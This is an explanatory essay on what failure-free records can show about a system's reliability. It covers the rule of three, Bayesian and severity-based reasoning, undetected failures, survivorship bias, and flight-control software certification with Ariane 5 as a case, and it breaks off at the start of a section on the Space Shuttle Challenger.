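# Whether the absence of observed failure shows that a system is adequate

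## What a run without failures can and cannot show

A failure-free record is a period of use, or a number of trials, in which nobody observed a failure. Engineers, doctors, regulators and users rely on such records to decide whether a design is good enough. Often they have little else to go on, because the failures that matter most are too rare, expensive or harmful to provoke on purpose. How well a record supports the conclusion depends partly on statistics and partly on how that record came to be examined rather than another.

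A driver has had the same car for ten years and pressed the brake pedal about 100,000 times, and the brakes have never failed. She concludes that they are good. That seems fair for another year of commuting on the same flat roads. It is much less clear for towing a loaded trailer down a mountain pass, since nothing in her ten years resembled that. Her conclusion also depends on the failure rate she would accept. At one failure per million presses, she would expect one failure in a century of driving at her current rate, while a regulator responsible for 30 million such cars would expect 300,000 failures a year.

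From here on, an adequate system is one that fails no more often than a stated requirement allows, under stated conditions, for a stated time. Without those details, "adequate" means little. Operating conditions are the circumstances and demands under which the system runs, and future conditions may differ from those in the record. Exposure is the amount of relevant use behind a record, counted in trials, hours, miles or years. For example, an airbag in a car that has gone ten years without a crash has no exposure, because it has never been needed.

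### From clean trials to a bound

A run without failures does not show that the failure rate is zero, even though zero is the observed frequency and the rate that makes the record most probable. *What to Do When Nothing Has Happened?* (2011), a talk to chemical engineers on process safety, describes analysts who ask in review meetings how often a particular accident occurs and are told that the rate is zero because the accident has never happened.

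A better approach is to ask which rates the record makes hard to believe. Let p be the chance of failure in one trial. The chance of no failure in that trial is 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, the chance of no failure in n of them is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. Choose 5% as the point where surprise turns into disbelief and solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

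Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If no failure occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

Suppose 1,500 patients take a new painkiller and none of them has a certain serious reaction. The bound is 3/1,500, or 1 in 500, because a drug with a higher rate would have had a more than 95% chance of harming at least one of the 1,500. The true rate may be zero, or it may be 1 in 1,000, in which case a million users would suffer about a thousand reactions. For the driver, 100,000 presses over a decade without a failure give a bound of about 1 in 33,000, which at her pace is one pedal failure every three years and four months. In general, dividing the length of a failure-free period by three gives the shortest average time between failures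 that the record does not rule out.

The rule comes from a 1983 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", by James Hanley, a Canadian statistician, and Abby Lippman-Hand. Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record so far, a vaccine trial with no major side effects and an airline that had never had a fatality. By 1995 surgeons had eagerly adopted keyhole operations and were reporting series with no deaths. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to well-known published series of appendix and gall bladder removals. None of the series contained a major blood vessel injury that cost a patient a limb or their life, but the upper bounds on the risk of one still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100. The higher bound corresponds to a series of about 25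 patients, which is too small to show much about safety. Eypasch and colleagues called it premature, or even irresponsible, to name an operation the method of choice because of one such study.

Adding several of these bounds together is misleading. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a paper in the University of Strathclyde's archive, combining bounds compounds the pessimism beyond the 5% that the rule is meant to allow. If each of a machine's ten parts has passed 300 trials, each part has a bound of 1%, and the bounds add up to about 10% for the machine. But if every part really did fail once in a hundred trials on average, the chance that all ten would pass 300 trials would be less than one in a trillion.

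### Stating a prior

The 95% in the rule of three means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would fail at least once in at least 95% of runs of the same length. It is often misread as a 95% probability that the failure rate lies below the bound. Giving a probability for a failure rate requires a prior, meaning the probabilities a person assigns to possible failure rates before seeing the record. Some Bayesian statisticians, who update a prior in the light of evidence, object to the rule.

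*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A contrast agent used in radiology causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at no more than 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. That limit seems needlessly pessimistic. However, the record does little to show that the new agent is safer, because an agent as risky as the old one would cause no serious reactions in 78% of groups of that size.

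Bayesian priors meant to express ignorance are commonly used for this problem, but they do not work here. The several found in textbooks give upper bounds on the contrast agent's risk ranging from 1.8% to practically zero. They also all assume a 50% chance that the agent harms more than half of the people who receive it, which no radiologist believes. Winkler and colleagues therefore used a prior based on opinion, in which the new agent's risk is on average equal to the old agent's and has a 95% chance of being less than five times as high. With this prior, the upper bound after 167 patients without harm is 0.11%.

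That result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. The curve they fitted to those two judgements puts about 80% of its weight, before the first patient, on risks below 1 in 10,000, a fifteenth of the old agent's. A radiologist who expected the new agent to behave much like the old one would not hold this view. But with the same average and a wide range of other strengths of belief, the bound never rose above 0.4%. The curve is also in print, so she can object to it. The main reason to state a prior is that somebody's expectations will shape the conclusion anyway, and stating them lets readers examine them.

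Their second argument is that a pessimistic bound is not always the cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the test never gave false alarms, she was certain to be ill. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) showed that, for a disorder affecting 1 baby in 250,000, a false-alarm rate of just 1 in 13,000 reduces the chance of illness to 4.9%. Using the rule of three's upper bound for the false-alarm rate reduces it to below 2%, so a pessimistic assumption about the test makes the baby seem less likely to be ill. Winkler and colleagues preferred to use everything they knew about such tests, and arrived at 5.3%.

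A prior for a contrast agent or a blood test can be based on older products. A new kind of system may have no predecessor, and then people disagree about the prior, as they do when engineers use Bayesian methods to predict how long software will keep running without failure.

### When a missing failure is evidence

The odds a person should give to adequacy after seeing the record are their prior odds, whatever those were, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the record if the system is adequate divided by its probability if the system is not.

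Suppose the requirement is one failure in 1,000 trials, and the concern is that the system instead fails once in 100. An adequate system has a 61% chance of completing 500 trials without a failure, compared with 0.7% for the inadequate one. The ratio is about 92, so someone who began at even odds should end up 99% confident that the system is adequate. After only 50 trials without a failure, the two chances are 95% and 61%, a ratio of 1.6, and the same person's confidence should rise only from 50% to 61%. A single failure is ten times as probable from the inadequate system as from the adequate one, and it takes about 250 trials without a failure to offset that evidence.

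This arithmetic shows that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false if taken literally. The essay collection Read the Sequences gives a short proof. The probability of a hypothesis before an observation is the average of its probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. So if seeing a sign would raise the probability, not seeing it must lower it. The size of the drop depends on how probable the sign was. Few animals turn into fossils, so a missing intermediate form counts only slightly against common ancestry.

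Elliott Sober, reading the slogan charitably, took it to mean that absence of evidence is typically not very much evidence of absence. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, offers another reading, on which such an absence is typically not *objective* evidence, because objective evidence needs likelihoods that do not depend on who is judging. Clean records often lack such likelihoods, because "inadequate" covers every failure rate above the requirement, from slightly too high to far too high, and the probability that an inadequate system produces a clean record depends on which of these rates a person has in mind. The example above gave a ratio of 92 on the assumption that every inadequate system fails once in 100 trials. If the worry had been a system that fails once in 500, the same 500 trials would have given a ratio of 1.6.

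Matthew Brewer, who studies arguments from absence in geology, defends them on practical grounds because they give scientists a framework for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses on which the arguments rest. When no failures have been recorded, the auxiliary hypothesis that most needs investigating is that somebody would have noticed a failure.

### Failures nobody noticed

The detection probability, d, is the chance that a failure is noticed and recorded if it happens. A trial adds a failure to the record only if the system fails and the failure is detected, which has probability pd. The chance of a clean record is therefore (1 − pd)^n, and the same steps as before give an upper bound on p of about 3/(nd).

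If the doctors in the trial of 1,500 patients had waited for patients to mention the reaction instead of asking about it, and one in ten of those who had it would have done so, then d would be 0.1. The same record would then give a bound of 3/150, or 1 in 50, instead of 1 in 500. To get back to 1 in 500, the doctors could either enroll 15,000 patients or ask each patient about the reaction.

The record alone cannot show whether failures are going undetected, because it depends only on the product of p, the probability of failure, and d, the probability of detecting it. A drug that harms 1 patient in 50, with nine in ten reactions unreported, is as likely to produce a record without failures as a drug that harms 1 in 500 with every reaction reported. Adding more patients will not distinguish the two drugs. That requires measuring d separately, and the natural way is to present observers with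 known failures and count how many they catch. This gives d only for failures like the ones presented, since observers who catch every rash may still miss every case of slow liver damage.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and run under the same conditions as future use. If 300 parachutes all open, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the failure rate for parachutes of their kind. But if one person packed all 300 in one dry week, and the cloth sticks when damp, the trials provide no evidence about how often damp parachutes fail, however many more dry ones are tested.

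### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics at Virginia Tech, has built a general account of evidence around the same idea. *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (Mayo 2018) presents it in a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a person has no evidence for a claim if nothing has been done to rule out the ways it may be false. Data that agree with the claim are not evidence for it if the method was practically bound to produce that agreement. In the strong form, passing a test is evidence for a claim if the test was severe, meaning highly capable of finding flaws, and found few or none. Mayo (2004) had already applied this idea to the absence of errors. A test that finds no error indicates that the error is absent only if the test would very probably have detected it had it been present.

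She uses her weight as an example. Three scales all show that she gained about four pounds on a trip abroad. They might all be wrong, but she also weighed herself holding three copies of her one-pound book, and every scale registered the extra three pounds. It would be strange if the scales worked for the books and were wrong only about her. Because she knew what the books weighed, adding them showed that the scales could have revealed a problem.

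When a record is clean, the claim "it fails less often than p" passes with a severity equal to the chance that a system failing at exactly p would have shown at least one failure. After 1,500 clean and fully observed trials, the claim of less than 1 in 500 passes with severity 95%, which matches the rule of three. The claim of less than 1 in 1,000 gets 78%, and less than 1 in 10,000 gets 14%. Because the same trials test some claims well and others hardly at all, calling a system "well tested" makes sense only if the claim is specified. If each failure has only a 10% chance of being observed (d = 0.1), the severity for even the first claim drops to 26%.

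Many Bayesians think severity has no place in judging evidence once the data are in, because all that matters is how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis, not what else the test might have found. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, agree that the severity of a test doesn't change the Bayes factor, the likelihood ratio between two hypotheses. But they think severity matters earlier, when researchers design the experiment and choose the hypotheses. The hypotheses should make specific and clearly different predictions, so that the experiment will probably produce strong evidence one way or the other.

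Van Dongen and colleagues also object that Mayo's severity measure ignores context. In one of her examples, water leaking from a plant has a measured average temperature of 152 degrees Fahrenheit, and the claim that the true average exceeds a dangerous 153 has a severity of only 0.16. The severity would be the same if the water normally ran at 100 degrees instead of 150, though they say countermeasures would then obviously be urgent. They may be right about the urgency, but the objection seems to confuse what the readings support with what the plant's managers should do about them, and managers have good reason to act on a danger well before it is proved.

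Mayo (2025) argues in *Severe Testing* that a Bayes factor can indicate strong evidence for a claim when little has been done to rule out the claim's flaws. One reason is that the two hypotheses being compared need not cover all the possibilities. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it gives an infinite Bayes factor for "90% of swans are white", but it does almost nothing to establish the 90%. Similarly, five trials without a failure favour "never fails" over "fails half the time" by 32 to 1, which is very strong evidence on the scale that van Dongen and colleagues reproduce. Yet a system that fails once in 100 trials on average would pass all five 95% of the time.

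A Bayesian can fix this by spreading a prior over all failure rates rather than just two, and Mayo grants that her complaint concerns Bayes factor tests, not Bayesian inference in general. For a complete record from a single system, the two approaches then give similar bounds. With a prior that treats all rates as equally probable, the Bayesian bound is 3/(n + 1), while the rule of three gives 3/n. Her other reason is harder to accommodate. A Bayes factor does not account for how someone selected the data or the hypothesis, and such selection is very common with clean records.

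### How the survivors came to be there

When failures are rare, a system can often complete a run without one. A system that fails once in 100 trials has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 trials without a failure, and it takes about 230 trials to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one. The table gives the chance of a run without failures for a few failure rates, assuming every failure is noticed.

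| Failure rate per trial | 50 trials | 500 trials | 1,500 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 8% | practically none | practically none |
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 0.7% | practically none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 95% | 86% |

Selection, meaning any process that removes or copies designs according to how they have performed, can raise the share of good designs, but how much depends on the designs it starts with. For example, suppose two types of design are equally common, each design undergoes 50 trials, and only those that never fail stay in use. If the better type fails at a rate of 0.001 per trial and the worse at 0.05, about 95% of the better designs and 8% of the worse survive, so about 93% of the survivors are the better type. If the rates are 0.001 and 0.002, about 95% and 90% survive, and the better type makes up about 51% of the survivors, barely more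 than the 50% it made up before selection.

Even in the first case, where the filter works, the survivors fail on average about once in 214 trials. That is nearly five times as often as the better type, because the few designs of the worse type that remain account for most of the risk. The 93% figure also depends on the two types being equally common at the start. If the worse type had been ten times as common as the better one, only 55% of the survivors would be of the better type. A filter can only select from the designs that enter it, so if the requirement is at most one failure in 10,000 trials, every survivor in both examples is inadequate.

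Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group from the members that remain to be observed. Suppose a manufacturer builds twenty designs that each fail on average once in 20 trials, tests each design 50 times, and shows customers one with a perfect record. The chance that at least one of the twenty has such a record is 80%. Mayo describes hypothetical investment funds that put together many portfolios at random and send out only the best performer, and a Texan who fires at the side of a barn and then paints the bull's-eye where the holes are thickest. The 50 passed trials are still some evidence for the design, as a Bayesian would say, but the customer also needs a prior, and the best guide to it would have been the other nineteen records.

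Failures can also be missing from the record of a single system. Between 2007 and 2010, more than 100 patients signed up for trials at Duke University in which a statistical model would match their chemotherapy to their tumour. The model had apparently done well when its makers checked it on held-out samples. Mayo recounts that a student had warned that the makers had removed over half of the original samples and kept those that fitted best. When outside researchers repeated the work and did the check properly, the model's predictions were no better than chance.

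Selection can hide failures without anyone being dishonest. Doctors once prescribed hormone replacement therapy to women after menopause partly because many observational studies had found less heart disease among those who took it. But those women were also healthier, better educated and less often obese than those who did not. When a large randomised trial tested the treatment, the risk of heart disease went up. More observational studies would have repeated the same error with greater precision. The hardest selection effect of this kind to correct is observer selection, in which a bad enough failure would have left nobody to record it.

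There are four questions to ask anyone who offers a clean record as proof that a system is adequate. They apply to the driver's brakes as much as to any larger system.

1. How much exposure is behind it? She has 100,000 presses, though perhaps only a handful of emergency stops.
2. Did the exposure come under the same conditions as the use to come? For the commute it did, for the mountain pass it did not.
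3. Would anyone have seen a failure? She would notice a dead pedal at once, but perhaps not brakes that need a little more road every year.
4. How did this record come to be the one examined? Drivers whose brakes gave out in the third year do not go around praising them in the tenth.

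## Flight-control software and the requirement of one failure in a billion hours

On a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot moves a stick, and software works out how far to move the control surfaces. If that software fails badly enough, the aircraft crashes. Regulators require each kind of system failure that could destroy a civil transport aircraft to have a rate below one per billion flying hours, or 10^-9 per hour.

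Regulators derived the figure from accident history, as the European guidance on the rule explains. Earlier airliners had about one serious accident per million flying hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. New designs were to do no worse. The regulators then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one failure in a billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of suffering a given failure in 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did not consider the requirement unreasonable, since an aircraft carries many critical systems, but they doubted that anyone could show that software met it.

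The requirement of one failure in a billion hours suits parts that wear out. Engineers can measure how long pumps last, and if one pump fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that it and an independent second pump both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. Software fails instead because of design mistakes, which are in every copy from the first day, so a backup computer running the same program on the same input fails at the same moment. A bridge builder can add thickness to be safe, but a programmer can't add a similar margin, because a tiny change in a program's input can produce a completely different output.

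A program with a fault fails only when an input triggers that fault, and nobody knows when that input will arrive. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calling such failures "systematic" describes only how a fault turns into a failure, and engineers need probability for them just as they do for failures of worn-out parts. Some engineers, however, conclude that a failure rate for software makes no sense. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, would prefer to say that a program's reliability is either 1 or 0.

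### A billion hours of testing

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a period of perfect working says about the future. They assumed that the program fails at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, so that its chance of running for t₀ hours without a failure is e^(−λt₀). For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, they treated all values of λ as equally probable. After t₀ clean hours, the observer's probability density for λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over that density gives

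P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It has a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour flight and a one in a million chance of lasting a billion hours. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine. The rule of three, which gives 95% confidence, requires three times as long.

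Engineers know something about a program before they test it, so Littlewood and Strigini also worked out how much prior belief would make up for a short test. Suppose the program must have a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and it has passed a 1,000-hour test. In one of their examples, an observer who is satisfied after the test must have already given the program a 46% chance of lasting that long. The test raised this to 50%, so almost all of the final confidence came from the prior belief.

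Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated the average wait for a single failure under a stricter requirement, a one in a billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. The wait was 114,155 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. They thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

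Computers have become much cheaper since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that engineers could now simulate very long periods of operation. They thought the main doubt was now whether the simulated conditions were right and whether the program that checks the answers would detect a wrong one, and their general conclusion stood.

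### Looking inside the program

The reasoning so far treats the program as a black box. Engineers also know how the program is built, and they repair the faults they find, so a model of its internal structure, or of how it improves with repairs, could perhaps replace some of the testing.

Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. Removing the rare ones that remain takes longer and improves the program less. In data from some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to an experimental program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% over six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight-control requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take an average of 340,000 years.

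A more promising idea is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority answer. If each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. Testers could establish the error rate of each version fairly quickly, but independence is harder to establish. Butler and Finelli point out that the system cannot fail less often than the pair of versions most prone to failing together, so anyone who claims one system failure in a billion hours must show that every pair fails together less often than that. Showing this by direct testing takes as long as testing the whole system.

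A clean record is dangerous here because engineers can mistake it for proof that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as a sign of independence would calculate a system failure rate of about three failures in ten billion hours, more than 300 times too low.

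Experiments suggest that the worry is justified. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran each on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason, which is that some inputs are harder than others, so teams that never communicate still make mistakes on the same ones. Daniels and Tudor report an analysis of the same data in which three voting versions failed five to nine times less often than one. That gain is useful, but by Butler and Finelli's argument it would have to be a factor of many thousands, and someone would have to be able to measure it.

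### "Proven in use"

If nobody can test software for long enough before it enters service, a manufacturer may instead cite the record of software that has been in service for years. IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, calls this "proven in use". Its Annex D gives the amount of failure-free operation that would support a claim to each of the standard's four safety integrity levels. The table shows the hours needed at 95% confidence for software that runs continuously. A claim at 99% confidence needs about 50% more hours.

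| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours in Annex D | Hours in Ladkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million | 300,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 30 million | 3 million |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million | 30 million |
| 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion | 300 million |

The numbers again come from the rule of three. Annex D, as Daniels and Tudor reproduce it, uses the strict end of each band, while Ladkin's *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015) uses the lenient end, so the columns differ by a factor of ten.

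Few records satisfy the assumptions behind these hours. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on evaluating such systems, explains that the software must stay exactly the same, with no updates. The operating conditions must match those of the intended use, and somebody must have noticed every failure. The chapter also rejects accepting slightly different conditions in exchange for slightly less confidence, because software can work perfectly on one set of inputs and fail completely on another that looks almost the same.

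Ladkin, who developed his criticism of Annex D in discussions with Littlewood, gives two examples. In some critical software, a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode, in which the software stops doing its normal job. If that combination never came up for previous users but occasionally does for a new one, the new system will keep failing even though its conditions otherwise match the old ones. In the other example, developers who had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS assured assessors that their software had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly, revealing a dependence that no number of hours logged with GPS available would have exposed.

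Annex D recommends its method particularly for operating systems, but Ladkin considers this use close to infeasible. An operating system carries information from one moment to the next, so its chance of failing in the next hour depends on what has happened since it started. A fair trial would be an entire session from start-up to shutdown, and hardly any two sessions have the same inputs. He thinks the statistics can work, however, for simpler software, such as a reactor protection system that returns to a known state after every use.

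Daniels and Tudor go further and call the statistical models fundamentally flawed. They imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. Ten thousand copies would have collected 350 million failure-free hours, enough for level 3 in Annex D, and then all failed on the same day. This is a good reason to distrust exposure counted only in hours, but it is not an argument against using probability for software. Four years without a leap day do not represent operating conditions that include one, and Ladkin's conditions already exclude such a record.

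### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. Its two inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's position and movement, ran software taken largely from the successful Ariane 4.

The official inquiry board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to a calculation that aligned the units before launch but kept running for some 40 seconds after lift-off. Running it after lift-off had once been useful for restarting a late countdown on Ariane 4, but it had no purpose on Ariane 5. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could hold nothing above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the active unit shut down. The backup unit, running the same software, had shut down for the same reason a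 fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles so far that the rocket turned sharply and broke apart.

The engineers had considered protecting that conversion but left it unprotected because they reasoned, correctly, that the number could not get that large on Ariane 4. According to the board, they kept the useless calculation because it seemed unwise to change software that had worked well on the earlier rocket. Nobody tested the units beforehand with Ariane 5's actual flight path. The units therefore had no record of working under those conditions, and another hundred perfect Ariane 4 launches would not have changed that. The board also criticised a wider attitude among the developers that software should be considered correct until it is shown to be at fault. It recommended assuming that software is faulty until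 it is shown to be correct.

### Software with no faults at all

Littlewood and Strigini's even odds depend on a prior that spreads belief over all possible failure rates, which leaves no weight on a rate of exactly zero. That makes sense for a pump, but a program could contain no faults, and then it would never fail. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, considers this possible for sufficiently simple software.

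Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, worked out how much the possibility is worth. Let P be the probability, before any operation, that the software has no dangerous faults. Then its chance of surviving any period, however long, is at least P. If it does have faults, let q be its chance of failing on each demand, meaning each occasion on which it has to act. After n demands without a failure, the chance of m more is

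[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n].

Nobody knows q, but if it were high, the software would almost certainly have failed already, and if it were very low, the software would probably keep working anyway. The worst value lies in between, and an assessor who uses it will not overestimate the software's chance of continuing to work. Suppose a safety system in a fleet of cars has a 50% chance of being free of faults and runs for a year without failing. Even with the worst q, its chance of getting through another year is above 80%, compared with 50% under Littlewood and Strigini's assumption of ignorance. The chance falls to about 60% for ten more years and approaches the original 50% over longer periods.

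This may explain why certifying aircraft software seems to work. Certifiers follow DO-178, a document that sets out how developers should write, review and test the software, and do not ask for a measured failure rate. Its first editions gave no numerical requirements because no available method could show with enough confidence that software met them. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini described this as demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting other, insufficient evidence because nobody could prove that the software achieved it.

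Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini later suggested, in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), that careful development and review let certifiers assign a high probability to the software having no dangerous faults. Flight tests then need to support only the first few months of service with a few aircraft. If those months pass without a failure, they support the next few months with a larger fleet, and so on. When the initial probability of no faults is above 90%, a record without failures supports a useful prediction for a period up to about ten times as long as the record itself.

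The basis for the 90% is the argument's weak point. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that if a development method has succeeded on all of n projects, an observer who began in ignorance should give it a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding on the next. Ten successes out of ten give 92%. They presented this as disappointing because it is far from near-certainty that a product meets its requirement, but it is more than enough for the step-by-step argument. But nobody can know that the ten earlier products were free of faults. As Strigini and Povyakalo admit, people know only that those products passed scrutiny and ran for a long time without a visible problem. The probability of perfection therefore rests on earlier records of no observed failure, which have the same weaknesses.

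Aircraft software nevertheless has an impressive record. Daniels and Tudor counted 27,012 commercial jets in service and nearly 30 years of experience with the 1992 edition of DO-178 and its successor. They knew of no aircraft destroyed in passenger service because software developed under those standards had failed to meet its own requirements. If each jet flies 3,000 hours a year, a fleet that size flies a billion hours in about 12 years, although it runs many different programs in many versions.

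By Daniels and Tudor's definition, software fails only when it violates its own requirements. In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw partly because its software delayed the brakes on the wings and the reverse thrust until both main wheels carried weight, as specified. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down, also as specified. None of these accidents was a software failure by that definition. Strigini and Povyakalo count any behaviour that violates a safety requirement in actual use as a failure, whatever the written specification says. The probability that a program has no faults in this sense must include the chance that its specification was wrong, and a proof that the program follows the specification does not reduce that chance.

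Littlewood and John Rushby found a way to base a reliability estimate on the chance that software has no faults, while applying that standard only to simple software. One channel of a system does the ordinary work, and a second, much simpler channel only brings the system to a safe state when the first fails. Suppose the first channel fails on one demand in 1,000, and an assessor judges that the second has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any fault. The system then fails on at most about one demand in a million from these causes. In the chapter that describes their method, an allowance of 1 in 100,000 for mistakes common to both channels makes up most of the result.

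### The least favourable prior

All these arguments require an assessor to state a prior, but few engineers can honestly give a full probability distribution over possible failure rates. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs and then uses whichever prior consistent with them is least favourable to the software. Strigini and Povyakalo's search for the worst q was an example, with P as the only stated belief.

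Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much failure-free operation this caution requires. The software they consider acts only on demand, like the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. An assessor wants a 99% chance that it will handle the next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the software must first handle 4,602 demands without a failure.

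Now suppose the assessor keeps only two facts from that uniform prior. There is a one in a million chance that the failure probability is at most one in a million, and a one in 10,000 chance that it is at most one in 10,000. Under the least favourable of the many priors that fit both statements, the software needs 46,861 failure-free demands, ten times as many as under the uniform prior. This least favourable prior puts nearly all its weight on a single failure probability of about 1 in 4,200. After that many demands without failure, much higher values would have lost nearly all their weight, and much lower ones would make a failure in the next 46 demands unlikely.

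The calculation assumes that demands are independent, that each has the same chance of failure, and that testers detect every failure. It also starts from a pessimistic belief, with the assessor 99.99% sure that the software fails more than once in 10,000 demands. Salako and Muhammad chose this starting point for comparison with the uniform prior, and a real assessor with good evidence about the design would start with different beliefs. The result still shows how much of the confidence in the first calculation came from the shape of a curve that nobody had evidence for. If one failure occurs, the total number of demands needed rises to 9,229 with the uniform prior and 52,320 with the least favourable one. If the assessor had set the second threshold at 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, no number of successes after a single failure would be enough.

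### When more successes lower confidence

Tests may also be correlated, so that one success makes the next more likely, for instance because all the test inputs happen to be easy. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines how conservative confidence changes when an assessor cannot rule out correlation.

In the first example, the software must fail at most once in 10,000 demands, and the assessor starts out 75% confident that it fails no more than once in 100,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, every success raises confidence that the software meets the requirement. If the tests may be correlated, that confidence rises for a while and then falls as successes continue.

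A longer run of passed tests can shift the likelihood ratio towards software that misses the requirement. In the least favourable explanation of a clean record, the software is slightly worse than the requirement and its results are perfectly correlated, so it either passes every test or fails every test. Such software has a 99.99% chance of passing them all, whether there are ten or ten million. Good software whose failures are independent and average one in 100,000 demands has only a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million.

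Suppose the assessor gives perfect correlation of this kind a probability of 1%. In their model, confidence climbs from 75% to about 97% after 50,000 clean tests, drops to 34% after 500,000 and is below 1% after a million. Because these figures are the lowest that the assessor's stated beliefs allow, the drop shows only that further successes of the same kind cannot rule out this correlation as the explanation, not that the software has probably got worse. The assessor would do better to spend the time checking that the inputs are representative and that the program marking the answers catches known errors.

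The decline disappears if the software might have no faults, because perfect software would pass any number of tests. With a 70% prior probability of perfection and the same 1% for correlation, confidence approaches 98.6% as successful tests accumulate. An early failure or two can also help, because perfectly correlated results could not include both failures and successes. Confidence can then grow towards certainty if the assessor's initial doubts about independence are not too strong, but this takes many more successful tests.

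## The Space Shuttle: damage that did not cause a crash

Unlike a program that completes a run, a rocket booster leaves something to inspect afterwards. NASA recovered the Space Shuttle's boosters from the sea after launch, and engineers repeatedly found burnt rubber in joints that hot gas was not supposed to reach. On 28 January 1986, gas leaked right through one of those joints. The Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

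The 24 earlier flights had all returned safely. By the calculation behind the rule of three, that record is compatible with a loss rate of up to about 12% per flight. NASA's managers put the rate near 1 in 100,000 and its working engineers near 1 in 100. Twenty-four safe returns would be almost certain at the managers' rate and 79% likely at the engineers' rate. The likelihood ratio is only 1.3, so choosing between the two estimates required evidence beyond the safe returns.

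### Rings that were not supposed to burn

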